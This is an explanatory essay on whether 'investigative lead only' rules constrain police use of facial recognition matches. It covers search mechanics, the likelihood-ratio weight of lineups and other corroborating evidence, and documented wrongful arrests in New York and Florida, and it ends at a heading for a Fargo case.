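# Do "investigative lead only" rules constrain how people act on AI outputs?

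## What does an "investigative lead only" rule require?

Police forces use facial recognition software to identify unknown faces, usually from security camera stills. The software compares a face with a database of known people and returns the people whose faces look most similar. Many forces have an "investigative lead only" rule, which means that a result can justify further inquiry about a person but cannot by itself justify an arrest or a search.

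Police run these searches routinely. The New York City Police Department has done so since 2011. Its examiners received 9,850 requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, according to the department's question-and-answer page, *Facial Recognition*. British police ran 252,798 searches in 2024, according to a 2026 briefing from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology.

In the United States, the rule relies on the constitutional standard of probable cause, which police must meet to make an arrest or obtain a warrant. Probable cause roughly means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the crime. A police force that adopts the rule concedes in advance that a face match does not meet this standard.

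Much of the wording in use goes back to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Face Recognition Policy Template*, a model policy that the US Justice Department funded and first released in 2017. It includes a warning for agencies to send with every result, saying that the result is only an investigative lead and "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE ...". The template also describes the technology as "akin to a more reliable eye witness", which may be inconsistent with that warning.

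### From a camera still to an arrest

Suppose a camera records a robbery in New York and nobody recognises the robber. The detective sends a still from the footage, called the probe image, to the NYPD's facial recognition unit with a case number. The department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), revised on February 4, allows only the unit's trained staff to use the software. One of them checks the request against a list of permitted purposes and selects the image to search. Staff may crop the image, rotate it or correct its brightness, but may not alter the face.

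The software turns the probe image into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of photographs in the gallery, the database of known faces. New York's gallery holds arrest and parole photographs. SWGDE, a US working group on digital forensic evidence, explained in 2022 that the algorithms rely on whatever patterns their developers find useful for detecting similarity, and that these patterns do not correspond one to one with eyes, noses or mouths.

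The software returns a candidate list, which is a set of similar faces ranked by score. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes two settings that control the list in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). One sets how many faces to return, and the other sets how similar a face must be to appear. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces for its tests. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that the search behind Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit returned 243 candidates, and that the examiner chose the face the software had ranked ninth.

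So a person chooses the suspect. A trained examiner compares the candidates with the probe image, feature by feature (ears, hairline, scars, tattoos), and decides whether to pass any of them on. In New York, other examiners then review the choice and a supervisor decides whether to give final approval. The Detroit Police Department (2024) has described a similar sequence, in which one analyst, a second analyst and a supervisor each review the candidates before the department issues a lead report. If no candidate passes these checks, the detective receives a negative result.

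The examiners send an approved candidate to the detective in a lead report, which in New York contains the probe image and a notice that the match does not amount to probable cause. The detective then investigates by ordinary means, which may include looking for phone records, checking where the person was that day, or showing a witness a photo lineup, a set of photographs, including the suspect's, from which the witness tries to pick the offender. A detective who thinks the evidence reaches probable cause applies for an arrest warrant or, where the law allows, makes the arrest without one. A judge who considers the application knows about the match only if the detective has mentioned it.

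Nearly all the checks in this chain happen before the handover, which comes before the arrest. These checks mostly test whether two faces look alike.

### Why the search returns lookalikes

When police use the software for investigations, it returns somebody no matter who the robber is. Grother's slides from September 2025 contrast "lights out" identification, in which the system applies a minimum score and determines the result without human review, with "investigation", in which the minimum is zero and a human reviews the top of the list. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, used the same definition in its tests of commercial algorithms. It also reported that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one.

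If the robber has no photograph in the gallery, every face on the list belongs to someone else. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that the investigator cannot know beforehand whether the robber is in the gallery. A larger gallery makes the problem worse because it holds more people who happen to resemble the robber, so the closest wrong match is a better likeness.

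A minimum score is an effective remedy when the photographs are good. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images, and the algorithm put the right person first every time. With a suitable threshold, it also returned nobody when the person was absent. But those probe images were clear, with around 200 pixels between the eyes. Pangelinan and colleagues degraded police mugshots, in the worst case to about five pixels between the eyes. A threshold they had set on good images then rejected almost everything, so fewer than 2 percent of the people who were in the gallery were recognised. Police who want leads from bad footage therefore have a reason to leave the threshold off and let an examiner sort the list.

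Pangelinan and colleagues propose a different signal, which is whether ten separately trained versions of one algorithm all rank the same person first for a probe image. When the person was in the gallery and all ten agreed, they were right at least 97 percent of the time. When the person was absent, the ten usually disagreed, but in roughly 2 to 8 percent of searches they all chose the same wrong person. The method also missed more than half of the genuine matches at the lowest image quality. It might warn an examiner that the robber is probably not in the gallery, but a match would still not be an identification.

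Examiners also find it hard to pick the right person from a candidate list. Argueta and colleagues cite a test in which professionals compared a probe image with the eight passport photographs that older software had ranked most similar, out of a gallery of over a million, and identified the right person about 70 percent of the time. They also cite later work which found that more accurate algorithms made the task harder, because the wrong faces on the list looked more like the person in the probe image.

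All this concerns retrospective facial recognition, which searches a stored image after an event. Live facial recognition scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. When it finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide what to do. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts that London's Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25 were correct. The legal position also differs. The police or a court already want the people on a watchlist of suspects, so the remaining question is whether the passer-by is one of them, and an officer can ask. In a retrospective search, the match may be the only thing connecting the person to the crime. American policies mostly separate the two kinds of search. New York does not run live searches, and Detroit prohibits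 them.

### What four sets of rules forbid

Detroit's first policy shows that an "investigative lead only" rule can require little of investigators after a match. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019) took effect on September 19, 2019. It confined searches to still images and to violent crimes and serious home invasions, required two examiners and a supervisor to sign off on every lead, and made any breach punishable by dismissal. After a match, the requesting investigator had to treat it as a lead and "continue to conduct a thorough and comprehensive investigation". Every report carried the federal warning almost word for word, telling detectives to rely on "further investigation and investigation and investigative resources" [sic]. The directive did not expressly ban arresting someone on a match or specify what a thorough investigation had to find, so a detective could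 hardly be sure what would violate the rule.

The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center, a state police office that runs searches for other agencies, has a clearer rule with a narrower scope. Under its *Face Recognition Policy* (2026), results are "advisory in nature" and "do not establish probable cause". The policy applies to people who work in direct support of the center. The detective who receives the result usually works somewhere else, so the center can only caution that detective and screen what it sends out. It has tightened this screening since its *Face Recognition Policy* (2019) by adding a background check, in which the analyst compares a possible match with the known facts of the case before releasing the name. The older policy also told staff to attach the warning to "any identification provided to the requestor", which undercut the warning by calling the result an identification.

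New York's policy covers the most actions of the four. A match alone cannot justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant, and the assigned investigator must establish probable cause "with other corroborating evidence" before any arrest. The policy does not define what counts as corroborating. It uses the same verb for the detective's background check on the candidate, which could turn up evidence as weak as an earlier arrest in the neighbourhood. The NYPD states that it has never arrested anyone solely on facial recognition results, but an arrest that followed a match and a witness's choice from a lineup would not contradict that claim.

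The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) can only make recommendations to police forces. Its *Guiding Principles for Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, written with a partner institute, limits results to generating leads. Elsewhere, the IACP has called a result "a strong clue, and nothing more", which police must corroborate before concluding who the person is. The Major Cities Chiefs Association's *FRT in Modern Policing* (2021) similarly recommends handling results as "tips/leads only", but states that its recommendations are not "bright-line requirements".

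### Five forms, from weakest to strongest

These texts use "investigative lead only" to name several different measures. A rough way to rank them is by how much each relies on the restraint of an investigator who wants to solve the case.

A printed warning states what the match is not, but it doesn't prohibit any specific action, so the reader still decides how to use the match.

A ban on arresting someone because of the match alone is a sole-basis rule, which forbids a stated action when an AI output is the only ground for it. Because the rule names an action, a supervisor or a court can at least ask whether someone took that action. But unless the rule also defines what other evidence is required, almost any second piece of evidence will satisfy it.

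Requiring a second reviewer gives part of the decision to someone else, who leaves a signature that an auditor can find later. How much this achieves depends on what the reviewer looks at. A second examiner who agrees that two faces are alike has confirmed only the likeness, so a good lookalike would pass. In August 2023, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) set a more demanding rule that made the arrest itself subject to review. It required written approval from two commanding officers before an investigator could make an arrest or request a warrant after a match. Where reviewers see only faces, a second-reviewer requirement arguably ranks below a flat ban.

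Some newer rules forbid any lineup unless police already have independent evidence linking the person to the crime. This evidence must not derive from the match or from the person's resemblance to the probe image. The requirement prevents the quickest workaround to a sole-basis rule, which is to show the matched face to a witness and count the witness's choice as the second piece of evidence. That choice may add little, since the software picked the face for its likeness to the offender's. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect by facial recognition "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence". Detroit accepted a similar ban in 2024, in the settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

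Disclosure to the judge and the defence involves people outside the police. Detroit's 2024 terms require investigators to attach the lead report to any warrant request for a person it names. A judge can then see the poor probe image, and a plain statement that a result is always false when the suspect is not in the database, before anyone makes an arrest. Disclosure to the defence usually comes later, when the person may already have spent time in jail. The Major Cities Chiefs Association recommends making the results available in discovery, the process in which prosecutors hand over material to the accused, and New York passes them to prosecutors for that purpose. Disclosure does not forbid any arrest, so it belongs at the top of the ranking only if judges read the report and defence lawyers use it.

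### The case for the rule, and the objection

Police organizations defend the rule as a way to keep a useful tool while leaving the decision to people. The National Sheriffs' Association's *Facial Recognition* compares the software to a sketch artist, perhaps a more accurate one, who still provides only a lead for officers to verify. Some police sketches resemble the wrong person, but nobody proposes to abolish them for that reason. New York's 2,510 possible matches in 2019 included leads in 68 murders and 66 rapes, and some of those cases might otherwise have had no suspect. These figures do not show how many leads pointed to the right person. The Major Cities Chiefs Association limits its advice to systems in which a trained examiner reviews the candidates, and says that best practices would have prevented the documented misuses.

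The security industry makes a similar argument. In *Facial recognition is solving crimes*, Erickson and Merkle count seven reported cases of alleged wrongful arrest in six years and find that in each case, people failed to establish probable cause properly. Erickson heads the industry's trade association and Merkle advises a facial recognition company, so they have an interest in blaming people rather than the technology, but the industry's critics largely agree with them on this point.

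Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, also counted at least seven wrongful arrests, and stressed that these were only the known ones. Wessler is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Robert Williams in his case against Detroit. He argues that some officers treated the match as an identification despite the warning, while others investigated further but went straight to a lineup, which repeated the error. He lists poor training, pressure to close cases and a bias toward trusting computers as possible causes. Psychologists call this bias automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to discount evidence against it. The police bodies see a case for better policies and training, but Wessler concludes that a safeguard that depends on officers doubting the match has already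 failed too often, and that cities should bar police from using the technology. More than 20 jurisdictions had done so by April 2024.

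## What counts as independent evidence after a match?

A rule that a match can't be the sole basis for an arrest no longer prevents the arrest once a witness has picked the matched person from a lineup, even if the witness and the software responded to the same likeness. The detective has then followed the rule, although nobody has checked anything except the person's looks.

Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182*, which became law in 2024, a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, and police also need "additional, independently obtained evidence". The word "independently" is difficult to apply because a lineup's result may be far from statistically independent of the software's match, even though it is independent in the everyday sense that it comes from a separate procedure with a separate person.

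### How much a second piece of evidence adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 to 1 that a suspect is the offender equal a probability of 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspect is innocent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies them by 10.

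With two pieces of evidence the ratios multiply, but the second ratio has to take the first piece as given. For a witness's choice that follows a match, it is:

P(witness picks suspect | guilty and matched) ÷ P(witness picks suspect | innocent and matched)

Here P means probability and the bar means "given that". The bottom half concerns only innocent people whom a face search has selected. The two pieces of evidence count as independent only if the match doesn't change these probabilities. In a lineup it does, because most innocent people look little like the robber, but those at the top of a candidate list look a lot like him, so witnesses will pick them more often. That raises the bottom half. The top half hardly changes, since the real robber looks the same however police found him, so the ratio falls.

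*When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) contrasts this with a case in which investigators wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings. His fingerprint resembled the bomber's, but that gave no reason to expect that his face did too, so a witness who picked him from a lineup would have added new evidence.

Fitzgerald, a psychologist, also shows that the problem predates the software. One crime victim accused Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man, after seeing him on the street, and four other victims then picked him from lineups. The five identifications may be weaker evidence than they seem, because Haynesworth came under suspicion for his appearance and the other four victims may have been reacting to the same likeness.

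### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the offender is in the gallery half the time, and the software ranks him first in 90 percent of those cases. In 1,000 searches, the top face is the offender 450 times and a lookalike 550 times. Suppose also that an examiner who sees only the top face accepts 90 percent of the true matches and 20 percent of the lookalikes. That produces 405 correct leads and 110 wrong ones, so about 79 percent of leads are right.

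The odds form gives the same answer. The odds before the examiner looks are 450 to 550, or 0.82. The examiner's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 3.7 to 1, or a probability of 79 percent.

Out of every 1,000 leads, then, 786 point to the offender and 214 to innocent people. Suppose the detective shows each suspect to a witness, and witnesses pick the offender 60 percent of the time. If they pick innocent suspects 5 percent of the time, they pick about 11 of the 214. If they do so 40 percent of the time, because the search chose these people for looking like the offender, they pick about 85.

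Suppose that phone location records place 80 percent of guilty suspects near the scene at the time of the crime, and 1 percent of innocent ones. A record that places a suspect there then has a likelihood ratio of 80.

| Evidence added to the match | Likelihood ratio | Guilty suspects it points to (of 786) | Innocent suspects it points to (of 214) | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 786 | 214 | 79% |
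| Lineup pick, innocent suspects picked 5% of the time | 12 | 472 | 11 | 98% |
| Lineup pick, innocent suspects picked 40% of the time | 1.5 | 472 | 85 | 85% |
| Phone near the scene | 80 | 629 | 2 | 99.7% |

A detective who mistakes the second kind of lineup for the first will estimate the risk of error at about 1 in 45, when it is nearer 1 in 7. Wessler argues that officers who follow up a match in this way make the result even less reliable. The arithmetic only partly supports him, because even the worse lineup raises the share of guilty suspects from 79 to 85 percent and clears more than half of the innocent ones. Using it is therefore better than arresting everyone the software finds, but it does harm when detectives treat its ratio of 1.5 as if it were 12.

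The 79 percent figure depends heavily on how often the offender is in the gallery, which the detective doesn't know, so he can't rely on it to justify an arrest. If the offender is there only 20 percent of the time, about half the leads are wrong. The worse lineup would then raise the share of guilty suspects only to about 60 percent, while the phone data would raise it to almost 99.

The phone figure also depends on the scene and the gallery. If the scene is a busy shopping street and the gallery holds local people, perhaps 10 percent of innocent suspects were nearby, and the ratio drops from 80 to 8. Requiring phone evidence would also miss 157 of the 786 guilty suspects in the example, and more where no records exist.

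### What witnesses do with lookalikes

The figures of 5 and 40 percent are guesses, but the research makes them plausible. Fitzgerald cites a mistaken identification rate of 50 percent in laboratory studies. If half of witnesses pick somebody when the offender is absent, and their picks are spread evenly across a fair lineup of six, about 8 percent of witnesses will pick the innocent suspect. If four-fifths of the mistaken picks land on the suspect instead, 40 percent of witnesses will pick him or her.

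In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, written for Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit, the psychologist Kovera (2023) explains that witnesses may pick the software's match so often because of the fillers, the people in a lineup whom police know to be innocent. In Williams's case, the software had selected him from a vast database because he looked like the thief, while a detective took the fillers from a set of saved photographs. Witnesses tend to choose the face that best fits their memory, provided the fit is good enough, so they are more likely to pick a lookalike when the fillers resemble the culprit less.

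*Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* reports an experiment with 8,925 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Witnesses Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects with ‘Unfair’ Lineups*, participants watched a short video of a crime and later saw six photographs, and they could answer that the culprit was not present. When only the suspect had a distinguishing feature, participants were more willing to pick the suspect and worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

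The best choice of fillers seems to depend on how closely the innocent suspect resembles the offender. In the first experiment in *Suspect-filler similarity* (2026), the innocent suspect's distinctive feature fitted the description of the offender. Fillers with only loosely similar features worked better, because witnesses recognised more guilty suspects without picking more innocent ones. In the second experiment, the innocent suspect's feature was identical to the offender's, and those fillers worked worse. A face search makes the second situation more likely, so detectives who follow ordinary advice about fillers may choose the wrong ones.

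Showing a witness a lookalike can also protect the real offender. In *Digital Detectives*, some participants saw a lookalike on a social media page before they viewed a lineup that contained the culprit. Only 11 percent of them identified him, compared with 45 percent of those who had not seen the page. If the match is wrong, an officer who informally shows a witness the matched photograph may therefore make the witness less likely to identify the offender in a later lineup.

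None of these experiments drew its innocent suspects from a police search. They support the direction of the effect more firmly than its size.

### The argument over Maryland's policy

In August 2024 the ACLU of Maryland asked the Maryland State Police, who were drafting a model policy for the state's police forces, to say explicitly that a lineup after a match is not independent evidence. It proposed wording from Detroit's settlement, under which a supervisor must check for independent evidence before any lineup, and police cannot arrest someone based only on a match and a lineup. The letter listed six wrongful arrests in which a false match led to a false identification by a person. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU in 2026, reported that at least seven arrests had followed tainted lineups. These cases show that the error happens, but not how often, because nobody has counted the lineups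 in which a witness correctly confirmed a match.

The State Police did not adopt the wording. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Model Policy* (2024) repeats the requirement for independently obtained evidence but does not mention lineups in that passage. It may even be weaker than the statute because it omits the statute's requirement for additional evidence "establishing probable cause or a positive identification". On a strict reading, the statute would require evidence strong enough to establish one or the other without the match.

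It does forbid officers to tell a witness beforehand that facial recognition produced the suspect, which helps guard against suggestion. Kovera describes an experiment in which witnesses to a staged act of vandalism viewed a lineup without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78 percent picked someone, compared with 33 percent when the instructions said he might be absent. But even a witness who knows nothing about the search still sees a suspect whom the software selected for resembling the culprit.

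Montgomery County's police go further and bar officers from showing the witness the same photograph that the search returned, according to Government Technology's *Safeguards Absent in Maryland Facial Recognition Policy*. This might help if the match was partly due to the lighting or angle of that photograph. But an innocent person who really does look like the offender will probably look like them in a second photograph too.

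In Government Technology's *Maryland Policy Will Dictate Police Use of Facial Recognition*, Scott Shellenberger, a Maryland prosecutor who helped negotiate the law, defended facial recognition as the modern version of leafing through a book of mugshots. He has a point, because police have long found suspects by their appearance. But a witness with a mugshot book searches from memory, and likeness is tested only once, during that search. Facial recognition software selects a person for looking like the one in the image, and the detective then counts the same likeness again as evidence.

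Research on witness confidence supports a better reply, which is that the ACLU's rule would throw away some very strong evidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) pooled 15 experiments and found that witnesses who were highly confident straight after picking a suspect were right 97 percent of the time, against 64 percent for the least confident. If half the suspects were guilty, as was usual in these studies, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 33 and a little under 2. The finding seems to hold outside the laboratory. Wixted and Mickes, in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, discuss a study of real Houston lineups which reported that confident picks were highly reliable, even though an estimated 65 percent of the lineups contained an innocent suspect.

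However, Wixted and Wells limit their conclusion to fair lineups, in which everyone resembles the offender to about the same degree. They note that many witnesses would confidently but mistakenly pick the offender's identical twin. They also cite a large experiment in which the innocent suspect looked more like the offender than the fillers did, and in some conditions witnesses performed close to chance. Searching millions of licence photographs can create the same problem, because the search selects the people who look most like the offender.

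A lineup can pass the usual fairness test and still be unfair to a suspect found by face search. In that test, volunteers get a description of the offender, and the lineup fails if they pick the suspect more often than chance. In *Effects of cannabis on eyewitness memory*, the lineups passed even though the innocent suspect was the person raters had found most similar to the robber, which the study calls a "worst-case scenario". A face search works from the image itself, but the test relies on a verbal description, which leaves out most of what makes two faces alike.

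Police could instead take fillers from the same candidate list, so that everyone in the lineup is a lookalike. But police must know that the fillers are innocent, and anyone on the list might be the offender. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) also warn in *Lineup fairness* that when the fillers are too similar, even a witness with a good memory may struggle to identify a guilty suspect.

Until someone shows how to build such lineups reliably, the ACLU has the better case for a default ban on using the witness's choice as the only corroboration. Professional opinion may be moving the same way. Fitzgerald reports that the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which the FBI set up to write standards for face comparison, issued draft guidance, open for comment until May 2026, that advises against relying solely on an eyewitness. A ban would make it harder for police to act when they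 have only an image and a witness, but wrongful arrests also tend to arise in those cases, according to Kovera's comments in the Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013, Mass and Other States*.

### Clothes, records, second looks and confessions

Other kinds of evidence are harder to classify. Police look for nearly all of it because of the match, so this alone cannot disqualify it. A more useful test is whether the evidence would have come out the same if the suspect had looked nothing like the offender and nobody had mentioned the match. Phone records pass because their contents were set before anyone ran the search.

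Similar clothing can also count as independent evidence, since the software compares faces. Its weight depends on how many innocent people own similar clothing. If 90 percent of offenders still have the black hooded top seen in the footage, and 30 percent of innocent suspects own one like it, the likelihood ratio is only 3. A jacket printed for a club of twenty members could have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds. The jacket adds less if the examiner had already noticed it when choosing among the candidates, because the detective would then be counting it twice.

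A prior record often adds no evidence beyond the match itself. If the gallery is made up of arrest photographs, everyone in it has an arrest record, whether or not they committed the crime under investigation, so the likelihood ratio for having one is exactly 1. A history of the same unusual crime is stronger evidence, but it still does not connect the person to this crime.

An officer who compares the two photographs is repeating the examiner's test on the same material. Any remaining lookalikes have already passed both the software and a trained examiner. If the officer accepts 90 percent of the true matches and 80 percent of these lookalikes, a true match is only about 1.1 times as likely to be accepted as a lookalike. Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, likens comparing one suspect's picture with the footage to showing an eyewitness a single suspect, which courts have long regarded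 as suggestive. Yuen tested a lineup version in which participants compared the footage with the suspect and five other people. It improved accuracy, but only on the assumption that the lineup was fair and an innocent suspect ran no more than a chance risk of being picked. The officer's comparison is more useful for ruling people out, since the absence of a tattoo that should be visible can be enough to exclude someone. Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after Maryland detectives relied on a match and their own impression that the photographs looked similar.

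A witness who saw only the video is in much the same position as that officer. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) gives a legal definition of eyewitness identification that requires someone who saw the event and testifies from memory. Being able to look at the video while making an identification does not make up for not having seen the crime. Kovera cites an experiment in which people tried to find a live person in an array of ten photographs that did not include him. About 21 percent wrongly picked someone when they worked from memory, compared with 38 percent when he was in front of them as they chose.

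People are much better at matching photographs of faces they know than of strangers' faces, and get familiar faces right about 90 percent of the time. A colleague who sees the footage on the news and names the suspect before anyone mentions a match can therefore provide strong evidence. Asking an acquaintance to confirm a name that the police already have is riskier. In one Maryland case, a probation officer who was shown a possible match wrongly confirmed it, and the misidentified man spent several days in jail.

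A confession made after police reveal the match does not rely on resemblance, but it may still depend on the match, because a suspect who hears that a computer has identified him may decide that nobody will believe a denial. If 40 percent of guilty suspects and 4 percent of innocent ones confess in that situation, a confession is 10 times as likely from a guilty suspect as from an innocent one. That ratio falls as pressure leads more innocent suspects to confess. The content of the confession can be much stronger evidence. If the suspect leads police to stolen goods whose location they did not know, that discovery would count as independent evidence even though the match prompted the conversation.

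## How was the rule broken in the known wrongful arrests?

In more than half of the known wrongful arrests in the United States, a witness had picked the matched person from a photo lineup, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over one of the arrests. Police in these cases therefore had something besides the match. Whether they broke the rule depends on how their department had worded it, and a detective could often argue that they had not. Other cases are simpler, because police had little more than the match and their own opinion that two photographs looked alike.

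### The Washington Post's investigation

The broadest evidence comes from a January 2025 Washington Post investigation by Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* recounts that they identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

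Most of these arrests contradicted the department's own policy, according to *Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the Post's series. Officers often treated a match as confirmed after comparing the faces themselves or showing a witness a lineup. The Post seems not to have accepted either step as independent evidence, so some of these arrests may not have broken a rule that only forbids arrests based solely on a match.

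The finding is a count of departments, and it can't be converted into a share of arrests because a single uncorroborated arrest could put a department among the 15. The 23 departments are also unusual in that they kept detailed records and agreed to hand them over. Departments that ignore their own rules may well keep worse records, which would make the Post's figure too low, but that is a guess. The investigation does establish that uncorroborated arrests happen in many places, including places that prohibit them.

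The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests then known. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, which reproduces parts of the article, lists what went wrong:

| What police did | Arrests (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Failed to check an alibi | 6 |
| Relied on problematic witness statements | 6 |
| Failed to collect key evidence | 5 |
| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
| Ignored evidence that contradicted their theory | 2 |

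These failures total 22, or nearly three for each of the eight arrests, so most of the people arrested had several chances to be cleared. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, for example, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for the fingerprint and DNA results, which would have pointed to someone else. In St. Louis, Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail after a detective searched with a poor-quality image.

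The wording of some police reports suggests that officers no longer saw the match as only a lead. One report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a thief.

### New York: a lineup and a denial

On February 10, 2025, a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. PetaPixel's *Police Arrest Impossible Suspect After Facial Recognition Blunder* (2025) reports that she described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. The NYPD's software returned the mugshot of Trevis Williams as a possible match. Hell Gate's *Lawyers and Advocates Are Demanding an Investigation* reports that detectives put Williams in a photo lineup and the woman picked him. Police arrested him in April, and he spent two days in jail.

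Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. He was driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn at the time of the crime, according to S.T.O.P. (2025), a privacy campaign group. When he told detectives that he was not the man in the picture, one replied, "Of course you're going to say that wasn't you." Police charged him the next day without checking his alibi with his employer, according to K97 FM's *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed After NYPD Facial Recognition Error* (2025). Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

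ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny* quotes the NYPD as again saying that it never arrests anyone solely on a match. Spokesman Brad Weekes told reporters that the arrest also relied on the victim's identification, Williams's employment by Amazon and the questioning.

Each of these is weaker evidence than it might seem. The victim's choice may have repeated the software's error. Williams's employment was independent evidence, but many people in New York deliver for Amazon. The questioning produced a denial. Police could have come close to proof by asking Amazon who had made the delivery. Weekes confirmed that they never asked, and Amazon said it would have cooperated, according to Atlanta Black Star (2025).

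If the rule only requires something in addition to the match, the NYPD is probably right that it complied. In that case, the arrest is better evidence that the rule is weak than that the NYPD broke it.

### Jacksonville: what the judge did not hear

Robert Dillon's arrest is the best documented of these cases, but most of the details are allegations from his lawyers' complaint. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never visited Jacksonville Beach.

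The Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule that results were "strictly investigative leads" and that officers were to act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on the software. The rule did not specify what such a determination involved. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably have thought a lineup was enough.

The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, circulated images of the suspect to other agencies. Dillon's lawyers believe these were phone photographs of a computer screen playing the security footage. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a database shared by police across Florida. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the sergeant reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That number is a similarity score, not a 93 percent chance that Dillon was the suspect. The lawyers allege, without direct proof so far,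 that the sergeant's email included no warning to treat the result only as a lead and no count of the other candidates the search had returned.

O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon denied everything, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a distinctive scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell told him, "I'm convinced it's you." A few weeks later another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy that night and had not followed the man's exchange with the girl. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. O'Connell also asked for licence plate reader data, which had no record of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side.

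After six months without further work on the case, O'Connell applied for a warrant. The application repeated the 93 percent figure and said the manager had chosen the "same subject" the sergeant had identified by facial recognition. According to the complaint, it left out the plate reader result, Dillon's denial and his scar. It also left out the manager's earlier remark that the suspect was a regular customer.

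That remark was probably the most important omission. The manager's choice was persuasive mainly because she claimed to know the man by sight. But if she did know him, he often ate at that restaurant, which is unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away. The plate reader result is weaker evidence, since cameras miss cars and a person can travel in someone else's. A judge who knew all of this might still have signed the warrant, but would have had a reason to ask questions.

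A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. The Jacksonville Beach police would say only that the decision to go ahead with a warrant was solely the state attorney's office's. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer offered him a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

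The sheriff's own officers jailed the wrong man, Jalil Richardson, even though they had more evidence than a facial recognition match. A Jacksonville man had discovered that the car he had just bought was stolen. Action News Jax's *JSO*, a local television report, says an officer used facial recognition on surveillance footage of the sale and on a fake Georgia ID the seller had provided. The search returned an "85%" match to Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer then picked him from a lineup, as did the buyer's brother, who had been at the sale. One judge signed the warrant, and a second found probable cause after a hearing where Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again.

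Richardson was at work in North Carolina when the sale took place. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his attorney produced the timesheets. Richardson says he spent over 50 days in the Jacksonville jail, and Dillon's lawyers say Richardson was detained for nearly three months in total. He lost his job and his home.

The sheriff's office said that facial recognition was "one tool, but certainly not the only tool" behind the arrest. According to Action News Jax, prosecutors said that the match and the two eyewitnesses together gave them probable cause. Unlike the restaurant manager, these witnesses had dealt with the offender face to face, so their choices deserved more weight than hers. But they could still have mistaken a lookalike for the offender, and the buyer's identification in court probably added little, since he had already chosen Richardson's photograph. Three identifications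 and two judges therefore gave less protection than they appeared to. Richardson said the police had not tried to find out whether he was in Florida.

### Fargo: a search on the wrong photograph

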